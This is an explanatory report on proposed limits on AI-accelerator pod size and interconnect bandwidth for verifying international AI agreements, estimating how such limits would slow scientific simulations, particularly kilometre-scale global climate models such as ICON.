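# What limits on interconnect and cluster size would cost scientific computing and large-model inference

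## What limits on links and cluster size have been proposed, and why?

Interconnect limits are proposed rules on how many AI chips may work together and how quickly data may pass from one group of chips to another. Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on AI have suggested them to let a country keep running existing AI models while making it very slow to train a new frontier model, one at or beyond the level of the best existing systems. The chips are accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Climate models and physics and chemistry simulations run on the same kind of chip and often depend on the same fast links, so a rule aimed at AI training could slow them too.

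### Links between accelerators

The speed of a link between two accelerators depends largely on whether they share a server or rack. A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the delay on each message. Engineers usually measure bandwidth in bytes per second inside a machine and in bits per second on a network. A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gbit/s network link carries 50 GB/s.

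The fastest links join the accelerators in one server or rack into a scale-up domain, which works almost as a single machine. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives a bandwidth of about 600 GB/s for Nvidia's NVLink between the A100 GPUs of a well-equipped server, and about 32 GB/s for GPUs that communicate over PCIe, the general-purpose connection in ordinary computers. A common H100 server holds eight GPUs, and Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 joins 72 in a rack. A scale-out network of cables and switches connects these domains into a cluster. Links between GPUs in a data centre often exceed 400 Gbit/s, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A 400 Gbit/s link carries 50 GB/s, a twelfth of the NVLink figure.

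Frontier training has needed both kinds of network because no single machine is large enough. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one chip would need about 32,000 years for a training run of 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of a run's size). In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that finishing such a run within two years takes roughly 20,000 H100s running continuously.

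Those chips cannot work independently. Developers usually divide the cluster into groups, each of which holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. After every batch of text, each group calculates gradients, which are used to correct the model's parameters, and all the groups average their gradients before starting the next batch. Scher and Thiergart note that for most of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one group was 128 H100s. They estimate that each batch took about six seconds, after which each group had to send and receive about as much data as the model itself contains. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has no such step because each copy of the model needs nothing from the others.

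### Breakout time

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Existing chips would be kept, mostly in monitored facilities, where they could keep running existing models.

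Keeping the chips shortens breakout time, which is the time a state would need, after deciding to leave the agreement, to assemble and use a frontier training capability. Other states would have roughly that long to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that breakout could be too quick while large stocks of AI chips exist. They write that rebuilding might take a country a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They still prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, with an optional ceiling on yearly chip production so that no state can stockpile spare capacity.

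A state with tens of thousands of accelerators serving chatbots already owns the most expensive part of a training cluster. If fast links join those accelerators, the state can start training at once, and the run may be short. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses a three-month frontier run on about 32,000 GPUs as its reference case. If the accelerators sit in small groups with slow links between them, the state must either train over the slow links or replace them. Scher and Thiergart aim for limits that would make large training about 100 times slower, which would turn three months into 25 years. A state that is openly leaving the agreement would rewire instead, so the limits would delay it only by the time rewiring takes. A state cheating in secret cannot change the cabling without inspectors noticing, so it faces the whole slowdown. Interconnect limits are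 therefore a stronger barrier to covert training than to open withdrawal, unless the limits are hard to remove.

### Pod size, boundary bandwidth and how to fix them

A rule of this kind can limit pod size and pod-boundary bandwidth. A pod is a fixed group of accelerators with fast links inside it and restricted links to everything outside. Pod-boundary bandwidth is the data rate allowed between a pod and the rest of the world in each direction. The size limit restricts the training that can happen within one pod, and the bandwidth limit restricts what many pods can do together. The rule needs both limits because small pods with fast links between them would form a large cluster, and a pod of 20,000 H100s would still be a frontier training cluster even if its links to the outside were slow.

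The older approach is to build these limits into the hardware. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND introduced it in January 2024 as the "fixed set". Their immediate concern was export control. The subtitle of their working paper, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips otherwise subject to American export rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set would work. Each chip would leave assembly authorised to connect at high speed only to the other chips in its pod. A root of trust, a protected component used to verify the rest of the system, would guard the integrity of those connections, and the chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip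 in the pod. Repair remains an unsolved problem, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and a pod that rejects any chip from outside will also reject a replacement.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a looser version, the adjustable cap. Every chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of each chip it communicates with, and can communicate with only a limited number of them. Only a regulator or other trusted body can change that limit. This would suit an operator whose permitted activities vary, but the mechanism that raises the cap is an obvious target for attackers.

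Scher and Thiergart's alternative needs no new chips. Data centres would install network equipment with a physical switch that sets a pod's connection to either a normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or a very slow one, such as 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position without access to any code, data or model. Because a hidden radio about as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some forms of distributed training, they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio signals. Existing data centres could add this equipment, but they concede that a government could also remove it if it changed its mind.

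### Three reference limits

Three published proposals give numbers definite enough to test a workload against.

Limit A comes from the definitions in the MIRI draft agreement. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the total bandwidth between their hosts exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to run workloads together. The 25 Gbit/s threshold helps determine which chips belong to one cluster and does not cap link speed. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building, for example, are a covered cluster even if the links between them are slower than that.

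A covered cluster is legal, but its owner must keep it in a facility declared to the agreement's technical body and accept monitoring there. Smaller sets may stay outside. Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 partly because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the threshold by accident. They also considered how much computation 16 chips can do: at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The 25 Gbit/s figure is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Parshall adds that it permits standard commercial use of servers and does little to hinder someone training covertly across many sites, except with the smallest groups.

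The draft's definition covers scientific computing. Its examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", even though a later article lists climate modelling among the kinds of research that the agreement permits and encourages. For most scientific users, the immediate effect would be registration and inspection, but the draft also allows the technical body to restrict bandwidth and latency between chips in declared facilities.

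The same numbers could also serve as a hard cap, with no group of accelerators anywhere allowed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents or exchange more than 25 Gbit/s between hosts. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into large monitored sites, not imposing this cap. Parshall observes that 16 H100-equivalents is the smallest scale anyone has proposed to govern, and a hard cap at that size marks the severe end of the range.

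Limit B is Scher and Thiergart's worked example for retrofitted equipment, in which pods of 128 H100s are joined at 1 Mbit/s in each direction. They copied the pod size from the groups of GPUs used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the speed falls between their estimates of what inference needs and what an economical form of distributed training would need. They describe the figures as "illustrative and hypothetical" and say that setting real limits would require extensive engagement with AI developers. In later work, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a similar default of 1 to 10 Mbit/s between servers, which a company could negotiate upwards if its inference needed more.

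Limit C is a 2026 design by Lucid Computing, a company developing verification technology. Each pod is one GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs and 13.5 TB of fast memory, and a traffic shaper limits its external connection to 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. A router sends each inference request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to pass intermediate results to another. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours under these conditions. The company has not implemented the design or tested it adversarially, and an AI research tool generated the analysis behind both the cap and the 350-fold figure.

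| | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Scher and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing |
| Largest group | 16 H100-equivalents | 128 H100s | 72 GB200 GPUs, about 160 H100-equivalents |
| Bandwidth to other groups | 25 Gbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
| Share per accelerator | 1.6 Gbit/s (for 16 H100s) | 8 kbit/s | 14 Mbit/s |
| Time for one group to reach 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 3 months | 10 weeks |

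The bottom row scales Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 H100s in proportion to computing capacity, and the H100-equivalent figure for limit C follows from Parshall's estimate of about 18 H100-equivalents for an eight-GPU server of the same generation. A single pod under limit B or C would be a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, and it could pass the draft's prohibited training threshold within a few months without sending any data across its boundary. The limits would, however, obstruct a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would take one of these pods around two centuries. Limit A, if treated as a hard cap, tightly restricts cluster size but allows fairly fast links, while limit B allows eight times as many chips but almost cuts them off from one another. None of the three limits sets a figure for latency, although latency matters a great deal to some simulations.

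Under Limit C, Lucid Computing would turn every pod into an inference appliance that only accepts requests and returns answers. It expects this to be much more disruptive for work that needs direct access to stored data or research-grade custom code, and most simulation needs both. As written, the design would keep a climate model off the pod at any link speed, so only its pod size and 1 Gbit/s limit are useful for testing how much a simulation depends on its links.

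### The untested cost to other users

O'Gara and colleagues argue that rules targeting high-end AI chips for data centres can probably avoid affecting most activity outside AI, because these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This argument is convincing for phones, cars and office computers, but much weaker for scientific computing, where what matters is how much supercomputing is done on accelerators and the networks that join them. O'Gara and colleagues themselves list as an open question how limits enforced through network equipment could avoid harming uses other than AI training.

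Experiments have not answered this question. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, run on four GPUs in two servers, distinguished language-model training from the generation of text, images and video. It also detected a training method that exchanges data only once every 500 steps. They state that they did not test non-AI uses of accelerators, such as weather simulation.

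## How can the slowdown from slower links be estimated?

How much a slower link slows a simulation depends on how long each message takes and how much of the running time the processors spend waiting for messages. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of both. Researchers have also slowed the networks of working machines to test how real programs respond, but never by nearly as much as limit B would.

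### The cost of one message

The usual model of a message has two terms:

time = latency + message size / bandwidth

Ibrahim, Jaeger and colleagues (2008), in *Simulation of the Lattice QCD and Technological Trends in Computation*, used this model to estimate communication time in a particle-physics simulation. They assumed a latency of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) and a link bandwidth of 250 MB/s. The simulation sends data in large blocks, so latency contributed less than 1% of the total communication time.

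Latency multiplied by bandwidth gives the message size at which the latency and bandwidth terms are equal. This size is 250 bytes in their example and 50,000 bytes on a 400 Gbit/s link with the same latency. The transfer time of much larger messages depends almost entirely on bandwidth, so they are called bandwidth-bound, while much smaller messages are latency-bound.

With one microsecond of latency, a 1 MB message takes 21 microseconds at 400 Gbit/s. It takes about 0.3 milliseconds at limit A's 25 Gbit/s, 8 milliseconds at limit C's 1 Gbit/s and 8 seconds at limit B's 1 Mbit/s. An eight-byte message, enough for one number, takes about a microsecond on the three faster links and 65 microseconds under limit B.

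### From one message to a whole program

Amdahl's law (1967) gives the maximum speed-up a program can get from running on more processors. If a share s of the work cannot be divided, N processors make the program 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast. If s is 1%, 100 processors give a speed-up of about 50, and the speed-up can never exceed 100 however many are added. The law leaves out communication, which often takes a growing share of the time as processors are added.

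How fast that share grows depends on whether the extra processors are used to solve a problem of fixed size sooner (strong scaling) or a larger problem with the same amount of work per processor (weak scaling). Martins, Kjellgren and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling SU(2) to 1000 GPUs using HiRep*, tested both with a particle-physics code on LUMI, a European supercomputer with AMD accelerators. In weak scaling, the code stayed at about 40% of the chips' peak memory bandwidth from 64 GPU dies to 1,024. In strong scaling, that figure fell from 41% on 32 dies to 16% on 1,024, so 32 times as many dies gave only about 12 times the speed. Martins and colleagues think each die's share of the computation had become too short to cover the time spent on communication.

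The difference comes from the geometry of the problem. Many simulations divide a region of space into blocks and give one to each processor. To advance one time step, a processor needs the values just outside its block, which its neighbours hold. Processors swap these boundary values in a halo exchange. A cubic block with n cells along each edge contains n³ cells, and its six faces contain about 6n². Computation grows with the volume and halo traffic with the surface, so the traffic per unit of computation is proportional to 6/n.

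When P processors share a fixed region, n is inversely proportional to the cube root of P. Using eight times as many processors therefore doubles the traffic per unit of computation, and using a thousand times as many raises it tenfold. In weak scaling, both n and the traffic per unit of computation stay the same as P grows. Larger blocks would reduce the traffic, but doubling the edge of a cube takes eight times the memory, or sixteen times in the four-dimensional grids that Ibrahim and colleagues studied.

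The shape of a block matters too, because a long, thin block has more surface for its volume. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that, with a block of 4 × 4 × 4 × 128 cells, a processor sustaining 16 billion operations a second would spend 1.9 times as long communicating as computing.

### The same rule for a pod

A pod behaves like one large block. Its accelerators exchange halos with each other over fast links, and only the block's outer faces generate traffic across the pod boundary. In a pod of g accelerators, this reduces the boundary traffic per accelerator by a factor of roughly the cube root of g, which is about 2.5 for 16 accelerators, 4 for 72 and 5 for 128. The need for outside bandwidth therefore falls only slowly as pods grow.

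A hypothetical simulation shows how this compares with the proposed limits. Suppose each accelerator holds a cube of 500 cells on a side, with ten 8-byte numbers in each cell, and needs 0.1 seconds to compute a time step. The cube takes up 10 GB of memory, and each face takes up 20 MB. If every accelerator has its own 400 Gbit/s link, it can send all six faces in 2.4 milliseconds, about 2% of the step. The table shows what happens to a pod in the middle of a much larger run.

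| | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the pod | 2 × 2 × 4 | 4 × 4 × 8 | 3 × 4 × 6 |
| Data leaving the pod each step | 0.8 GB | 3.2 GB | 2.2 GB |
| Time to send it | 0.26 seconds | 7 hours | 17 seconds |
| Slowdown of the whole run | 3.5 times | 250,000 times | 170 times |

These figures assume that computation stops while the data move. The slowdown would be worse for the many real codes that exchange several layers of cells, or exchange them more than once per step. It would also be worse with faster accelerators, because computing would take less time but the transfers would take just as long. Even so, the differences between the limits are far larger than the effect of any reasonable change in the assumptions. This simulation could probably continue across pods under limit A, though considerably more slowly, but not under limit B.

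### The slowdown formula

For an existing program, an estimate can start from a measurement of how it spends its time. Let f be the fraction of its running time that goes on bandwidth-bound communication, and let bandwidth fall by a factor of k. The remaining time, 1 − f, does not change, while the communication takes k times as long. The new running time, as a multiple of the old one, is:

(1 − f) + fk = 1 + f(k − 1)

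If f is 0.2, a tenfold cut in bandwidth makes the program take 2.8 times as long, and a hundredfold cut about 21 times as long.

The formula assumes that processors wait idly during communication, but well-written programs avoid much of this waiting. In Martins and colleagues' code, each GPU computes the interior of its block while the boundary data are in transit, then computes the edge cells once the data arrive. If communication and computation overlap completely, the running time is the longer of the two times. The table applies both assumptions, no overlap and complete overlap, to a program with 80 seconds of computation and 20 seconds of communication.

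| Cut in bandwidth | No overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 2 times | 120 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 4 times | 160 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 10 times | 280 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 100 times | 2,080 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| 400,000 times | 93 days | 93 days |

If communication overlaps completely with computation, a fourfold cut in link speed does not lengthen the run. With larger cuts, communication takes longer than computation, and the run time grows in proportion to any further cut. Overlap can save at most the 80 seconds of computation, so it makes almost no difference when the cut is large. The last row shows the cut from a 400 Gbit/s connection to limit B's 1 Mbit/s.

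### Global operations

Some communication depends on latency and needs a separate estimate. Many simulations repeatedly add up one number from every processor, for instance to check whether an equation solver's answer is accurate enough. No processor can continue until it has the total. A common method adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ P stages for P processors. With 1,024 processors and 2 microseconds of latency per stage, the sum takes about 20 microseconds. Sending each eight-byte number takes less than a billionth of a second at 400 Gbit/s, so extra bandwidth would not help.

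A moderate cut in bandwidth does not harm these operations either, but a limit on links could slow them by adding delay. Suppose the equipment at a pod boundary raised latency between pods to 200 microseconds. If 1,024 accelerators were divided among eight pods, they could first add their numbers within each pod and then combine the results in three stages between pods. Each sum would take about 0.6 milliseconds, some 30 times as long as before. A solver that needed 1,000 sums per time step would spend about 0.6 seconds per step on them, whatever the bandwidth.

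Uneven delays may matter more than the average delay, because every processor has to wait for the slowest message. Underwood (2018) injected delays into a supercomputing network and found that performance followed variation in latency more closely than it followed the average.

### Measurements on slowed networks

In the largest of these experiments, Pedretti, Vaughan and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran the network links of Red Storm, a Cray supercomputer, at a quarter of their normal bandwidth (*Application Sensitivity to Link and Injection Bandwidth on a Cray XT4 System*, 2008). On 8,192 nodes (the separate computers in the machine), Partisn, a particle-transport code, ran 10.3% slower and CTH, a shock-physics code, ran 32.6% slower. The Partisn test problem stressed latency, which the change had barely affected. These figures are rough, because each comes from a single run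 and another CTH comparison on the same number of nodes showed a slowdown of only 13%. Changing the operating system on the nodes slowed Partisn by 49%, far more than the slower links did.

A later Sandia experiment is a better test of the formula because it used several levels of bandwidth, though on a smaller machine. In *The Impact of Injection Bandwidth Performance on Application Scalability*, Pedretti, Brightwell and colleagues (2011) cut the rate at which each node of a 160-node Cray could send data into the network by factors of 1.6, 2.7 and 5, while latency stayed about the same. PTRANS, a benchmark that does little except move data between nodes, took about 1.25, 2 and 3.8 times as long.

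Putting those results into the formula gives values for f of 0.42, 0.59 and 0.70. A single program should have a single f, so the formula fits only loosely. An estimate based on the mildest cut would have been too low for the deepest one, predicting a slowdown of 2.7 times when the measured slowdown was 3.8 times.

The other Sandia codes showed why. xNOBEL, which simulates explosives and the flow of materials, lost almost no speed at the first two cuts. It slowed markedly at the fivefold cut, but only in the largest runs. Pedretti and colleagues believe the code suddenly lost much of its ability to overlap communication with computation. CTH also slowed further with each cut. Charon, a semiconductor code whose messages average less than a kilobyte, ran at the same speed throughout, as the message-cost model predicts for a latency-bound program.

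Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory looked at a different kind of reduction. Their clusters use a fat tree, in which nodes connect to leaf switches and higher levels of switches join the leaf switches together. A tapered fat tree saves money by having fewer links at the higher levels. In *Characterizing Parallel Scientific Applications on Commodity Clusters* (2016), Edgar León and colleagues identified a representative set of the laboratory's codes and studied how sensitive they were to tapering. They turned off half the core switches in a working network to test this, according to *Predicting the Performance Impact of Different Fat-Tree Configurations* (Jain, Bhatele and colleagues, 2017). The laboratory then chose a 2:1 taper for its 2,688-node Quartz cluster, with half as many links going up from each leaf switch as going down to the nodes.

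In *Testing the Limits of Tapered Fat Tree Networks*, Taffet, Rao and colleagues (2019) halved Quartz's upward links again, to a 4:1 taper. On 224 nodes with no other traffic, an equation solver called AMG ran 1.4% slower and a radiation code called UMT 0.65% slower. When they deliberately flooded the shared links with traffic from other programs, the second halving slowed AMG by up to 7.4%. Taffet and colleagues advised against the deeper taper because it would save only about 3% of the machine's price.

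The formula can greatly overestimate the slowdown if all the time spent in the software library that handles messages is counted as bandwidth-bound communication. UMT spent 45% of its time in that library, so the formula would predict a 45% longer run when bandwidth is halved. The actual loss was tiny because the 45% included waiting caused by uneven workloads, the program overlapped some of its communication, and the taper did not slow the links between nodes and leaf switches. Taffet and colleagues found little relation between the time a code spent in the library and its sensitivity to congestion.

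A third code, the laser simulation pF3D, barely slowed under heavy congestion on the 2:1 network because most of its traffic stayed within groups of four neighbouring nodes. This is encouraging for pods, because a program whose heaviest traffic fits inside a pod depends much less on the links outside it.

Wang, Cherkasova and colleagues (2016) made the deepest bandwidth cut among these experiments, twentyfold, on a much smaller machine. In *Interconnect Emulator for Aiding Performance Analysis of Distributed Memory Applications*, they filled a 56 Gbit/s network with dummy data until only 2.8 Gbit/s remained for the program, a speed between limits A and C. They ran NASA's NAS Parallel Benchmarks, short programs that imitate the main patterns of scientific computing. Four took 20–40% longer, two (CG and FT) took more than four times as long, and one that needs almost no communication took the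 same time. None slowed when latency rose tenfold, because the benchmarks do other work while messages are in transit. But the cluster had only four nodes, so a global operation had few stages and each node had few neighbours.

### From twentyfold cuts to limit B

Limit B lies far outside the range of these experiments. Cutting a single 400 Gbit/s connection to 1 Mbit/s is a 400,000-fold reduction. If each of the 128 accelerators previously had its own 400 Gbit/s link out of the pod, the reduction is about 51 million-fold.

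Results from small cuts mostly show how much slack a program has. Graph 500, a benchmark that searches large networks of data, used only about 30% of the available bandwidth in Wang and colleagues' tests, so it could lose much of the rest with little slowdown. Overlapping communication with computation provides more slack. Once both are used up, the slowdown grows in proportion to the cut, even if it looked negligible before. A program with an f of 1% would be 1% slower after a twofold cut, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, but the formula gives a slowdown of about 4,000 times after a 400,000-fold cut. If f were actually 2%, the slowdown would be about 8,000 times.

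A large enough cut in bandwidth can also make latency-bound messages bandwidth-bound. A fivefold cut did not slow Charon because its messages were small and latency accounted for most of their transfer time. Under limit B, even Charon would be bandwidth-bound, because a one-kilobyte message takes 8 milliseconds at 1 Mbit/s, thousands of times longer than the latency of a fast network.

Old measurements may also be too optimistic because processors have sped up more than networks. Jain and colleagues simulated this effect for six networks, the fastest of which gave each node four times the bandwidth of the slowest. When nodes computed twice as fast as a reference processor of the time, the choice of network changed the running time of MILC, a particle-physics code, by 1%. With nodes 50 times as fast, it changed the running time by 65%.

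Accelerators already have much less network bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than the Cray in the 2011 experiment. With its network at full speed, the Cray could send 0.015 bytes for every arithmetic operation it could perform, and the deepest cut reduced this to 0.003. Nvidia rates the H100 at 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so with a 400 Gbit/s link it can send about 0.0015 bytes per operation before any limit applies.

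For cuts as deep as limit B, the more useful comparison is with running the whole job inside one pod. A job moved from P accelerators to a pod of g takes at most about P/g times as long, and often less, because a job of fixed size uses accelerators less efficiently as their number grows. The hypothetical simulation above, on 512 accelerators, would take up to four times as long in a pod of 128. If f were 0.2, spreading it over several pods would be slower than using one pod once the bandwidth between pods fell more than 16-fold.

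That option is available only if the simulation fits in the pod's memory. The 512-accelerator run holds about 5 TB of data, and a pod of 128 H100s has 10 TB of memory. On 2,048 accelerators, the same simulation would hold 20 TB, so its users would have to accept a coarser grid or a smaller region to fit it in the pod.

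## What would global weather and climate models lose?

Global weather and climate models would mostly lose detail. Today's record-setting models divide the planet into cells little more than a kilometre wide and need thousands of accelerators with fast links. Versions with cells about 10 km wide run efficiently on up to about 160 accelerators, so they would fit in a single pod under limit B or C.

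### Why the size of a grid cell matters

A climate model calculates how air, water and heat move between its cells, and it cannot directly represent anything smaller than a cell. The models behind the main international climate projections typically have cells 50 to 100 km wide (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026, *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*), while a thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres across. These models therefore estimate the average effect of storms from the general conditions in a cell, a method called parameterisation. With cells narrower than about 5 km, a model can directly simulate much of the rising air in a storm (deep convection). Simulated rainfall stands to improve most from this. *SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Chinese model of that name, says that rainfall errors in the tropics often overshadow the changes that climate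 models project.

Smaller cells also need shorter time steps, because a simulation can become unstable if a wave crosses more than about one cell per step. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) lists time steps for ICON, a model developed by German and Swiss institutions, of 75 seconds on a 10 km grid and 10 seconds on a 1.25 km grid. The finer grid also has 64 times as many cells in each layer, so each simulated day takes about 480 times as much computation. As a rule of thumb, halving the width of the cells multiplies the computation by eight.

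Climate scientists measure a model's speed in simulated days per real day. Klocke and colleagues judge that a speed of 30 makes it easy to study the daily cycle of weather and barely practical to study differences between years, and that simulations of several decades start to become practical at about 300.

### What the processors exchange

ICON assigns each accelerator a patch of the globe and the whole column of air above it. As the simulation advances, accelerators with neighbouring patches exchange halos, the data along their shared edges. They exchange nothing vertically because the model divides the atmosphere only horizontally.

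The ocean model also needs global communication. Fast waves on the ocean's surface link distant regions within a single time step, so ICON solves one set of equations for the whole surface. The solver repeatedly combines numbers from every processor and does very little computation in between. Klocke and colleagues ran ICON on 20,480 of the roughly 23,500 chips in JUPITER, a German supercomputer. They warn that the solver could become a bottleneck if ICON runs on more of the chips, but they expect a rewritten solver to let the model scale across the whole machine.

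The ocean and atmosphere models communicate much less with each other, exchanging energy, water and carbon once every ten simulated minutes. The ocean model can therefore run on ordinary processors while the accelerators run the atmosphere model.

### The largest runs

| Model | Year | Cell width | Hardware | Simulated days per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM | 2023 | 3.25 km | 32,768 AMD GPUs (Frontier, United States) | 458 |
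| ICON | 2025 | 1.25 km | 20,480 Nvidia GH200 chips (JUPITER, Germany) | 145.7 |
| SD3 | 2026 | 1.5 km | 24,576 Chinese accelerators | 205.7 |

SCREAM, which covers the atmosphere and land, won the first Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, an annual award for advances in large-scale computing. ACM's *Using Next Generation Exascale Supercomputers to Understand the Climate Crisis* gives its speed as 1.26 simulated years per day. ICON won the prize in 2025, according to DKRZ's *Hamburg climate scientists receive international award for groundbreaking achievements* (2025). ICON also models a full ocean and the carbon cycle. SD3, which has a much simpler ocean than ICON, was a finalist in 2026, according to 赵's *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (2026).

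The speeds are hard to compare because the grids differ. Klocke and colleagues adjust for this with the rule of thumb above, which reduces SCREAM's 458 to 26 on a 1.25 km grid. The same rule gives about 119 for SD3, so SD3 ran faster than ICON because its grid is coarser. SD3 also ran on chips with less than half the memory bandwidth of ICON's.

All these speeds come from short tests. ICON's record run simulated three hours, which takes about 74 seconds at that speed, and wrote no output until the end. Liang and colleagues criticise such brief demonstrations, although they timed their own record over one simulated day, which took about seven minutes.

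Both recent models already lose efficiency as they run on more chips. ICON ran 4.5 times as fast on ten times as many chips, and SD3 ran 3.1 times as fast on eight times as many. Liang and colleagues attribute SD3's losses mainly to communication. When they let accelerators send data to each other directly instead of through the host computer's memory, the full-scale run became 19% faster.

### Splitting ICON across pods

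No one has published a test of ICON on a network as slow as limit B or C, but its published grid and speed allow an estimate. At 145.7 simulated days per day, the model completes a ten-second step every 0.069 seconds. The atmosphere has 336 million columns of cells, so each of the 20,480 chips handles about 16,400 columns and a pod of 128 chips handles 2.1 million. If the pod's columns form a square, each side is about 1,450 columns long, and the pod has to send data for the roughly 5,800 columns along its edge.

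Each column has 90 levels. With ten variables per cell and eight bytes per variable, one exchange sends 42 MB out of the pod. Five exchanges per step come to 209 MB, so the pod must send about 3 GB/s (24 Gbit/s) to keep the run at full speed.

The ten variables and five exchanges are assumptions. Klocke and colleagues count 12.5 variables in ICON's atmosphere, and the model probably does not send every one in every exchange. Sound travels about 3.4 km in ten seconds, nearly three cells, so a model of this kind normally divides each step into shorter ones, which makes five exchanges plausible. SD3's shortest update interval on its 1.5 km grid is 2.25 seconds, which would mean four or five updates in ten seconds.

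| | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the pod | 16 | 128 | 72 |
| Data leaving the pod each step | 74 MB | 209 MB | 157 MB |
| Bandwidth needed for full speed | 9 Gbit/s | 24 Gbit/s | 18 Gbit/s |
| Time to send the data | 0.024 seconds | 28 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| Slowdown | 1.3 times | 24,000 times | 19 times |
| Plausible range of slowdown | 1.1 to 2.4 times | 6,000 to 97,000 times | 6 to 74 times |
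| Simulated days per day | 108 | 0.006 | 8 |

The low end of each range assumes a quarter as much data, as would happen if ICON sent half as many variables at four bytes each. The high end assumes four times as much, with ten exchanges per step and two rows of columns in each. The figures all assume that computation stops during transfers and that every pod contains chips as fast as a GH200. Limit C's newer GPUs would compute faster, so the proportional slowdown would be worse. The figures leave out the ocean, but exchanging all its variables once per ocean step would add about 5% to the traffic.

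Limit B would end these runs, because a single simulated day would take more than five months. Under limit C, a 30-year projection that takes 75 days at full speed would take about four years and occupy most of JUPITER throughout. Even at the favourable end of limit C's range, the model would simulate only 26 days per day of computing, a little below the speed at which Klocke and colleagues think comparisons between years become practical.

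Limit A has little effect on the halo exchange. On JUPITER, each chip has a 200 Gbit/s network link, and ICON's halos would use only about 1% of it on these assumptions, so the model could lose a great deal of bandwidth before it had to wait for halo data. Latency could still slow the ocean solver. If a message between pods took 200 microseconds, summing one number from each of 1,280 pods would take about 2.2 milliseconds. The ocean must complete each 60-second step in about 0.41 seconds to keep up with the atmosphere, so it would fall behind if its solver needed more than about 190 such sums per step.

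Limit A's wording is a bigger obstacle than its bandwidth. The links could support the run, but a hard cap based on the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster would prohibit it, because that definition covers any chips networked to run workloads together.

### Staying inside one pod

The 1.25 km version of ICON does not fit in any of the three pods. Klocke and colleagues needed at least 2,048 chips to hold it in memory, 16 times as many as limit B allows in a pod. Even with enough memory, a pod of 128 chips would simulate only one or two days per day of computing.

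A coarser grid solves the memory problem. If memory use is proportional to the number of cells, the finest grid that fits is about 15 km under limit A, 5.5 km under limit B and 5 km under limit C. ICON's published speeds, scaled to a 5 km grid, suggest that the model would run at roughly 80 to 130 simulated days per day on 128 chips. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports similar speeds, of 120 to 230 simulated days per day on grids of 5 to 10 km, for Destination Earth, a European Union programme that builds digital replicas of the planet.

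At 10 km resolution, a pod of 128 chips is close to the ideal size. A version of ICON with an ocean but no marine biology or chemistry ran at about 798 simulated days per day on 160 GH200 chips, with diminishing returns beyond that. If speed scales in proportion to chip count, 128 chips would give about 640 simulated days per day, enough to simulate 30 years in 17 days. At 512 chips, each GPU has only about 10,800 columns to process, too few to keep it busy. SD3's 12 km version ran at 376 simulated days per day on 48 accelerators and 1,492 on 384, so a pod would give between 500 and 1,000.

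Limit A would require a much coarser grid for long simulations. Klocke and colleagues calculate that ICON could simulate about 3,200 days per day of computing with 40 km cells on the equivalent of ten GH200 chips. A 40 km grid is finer than those used in most international projections, but far too coarse to represent thunderstorms.

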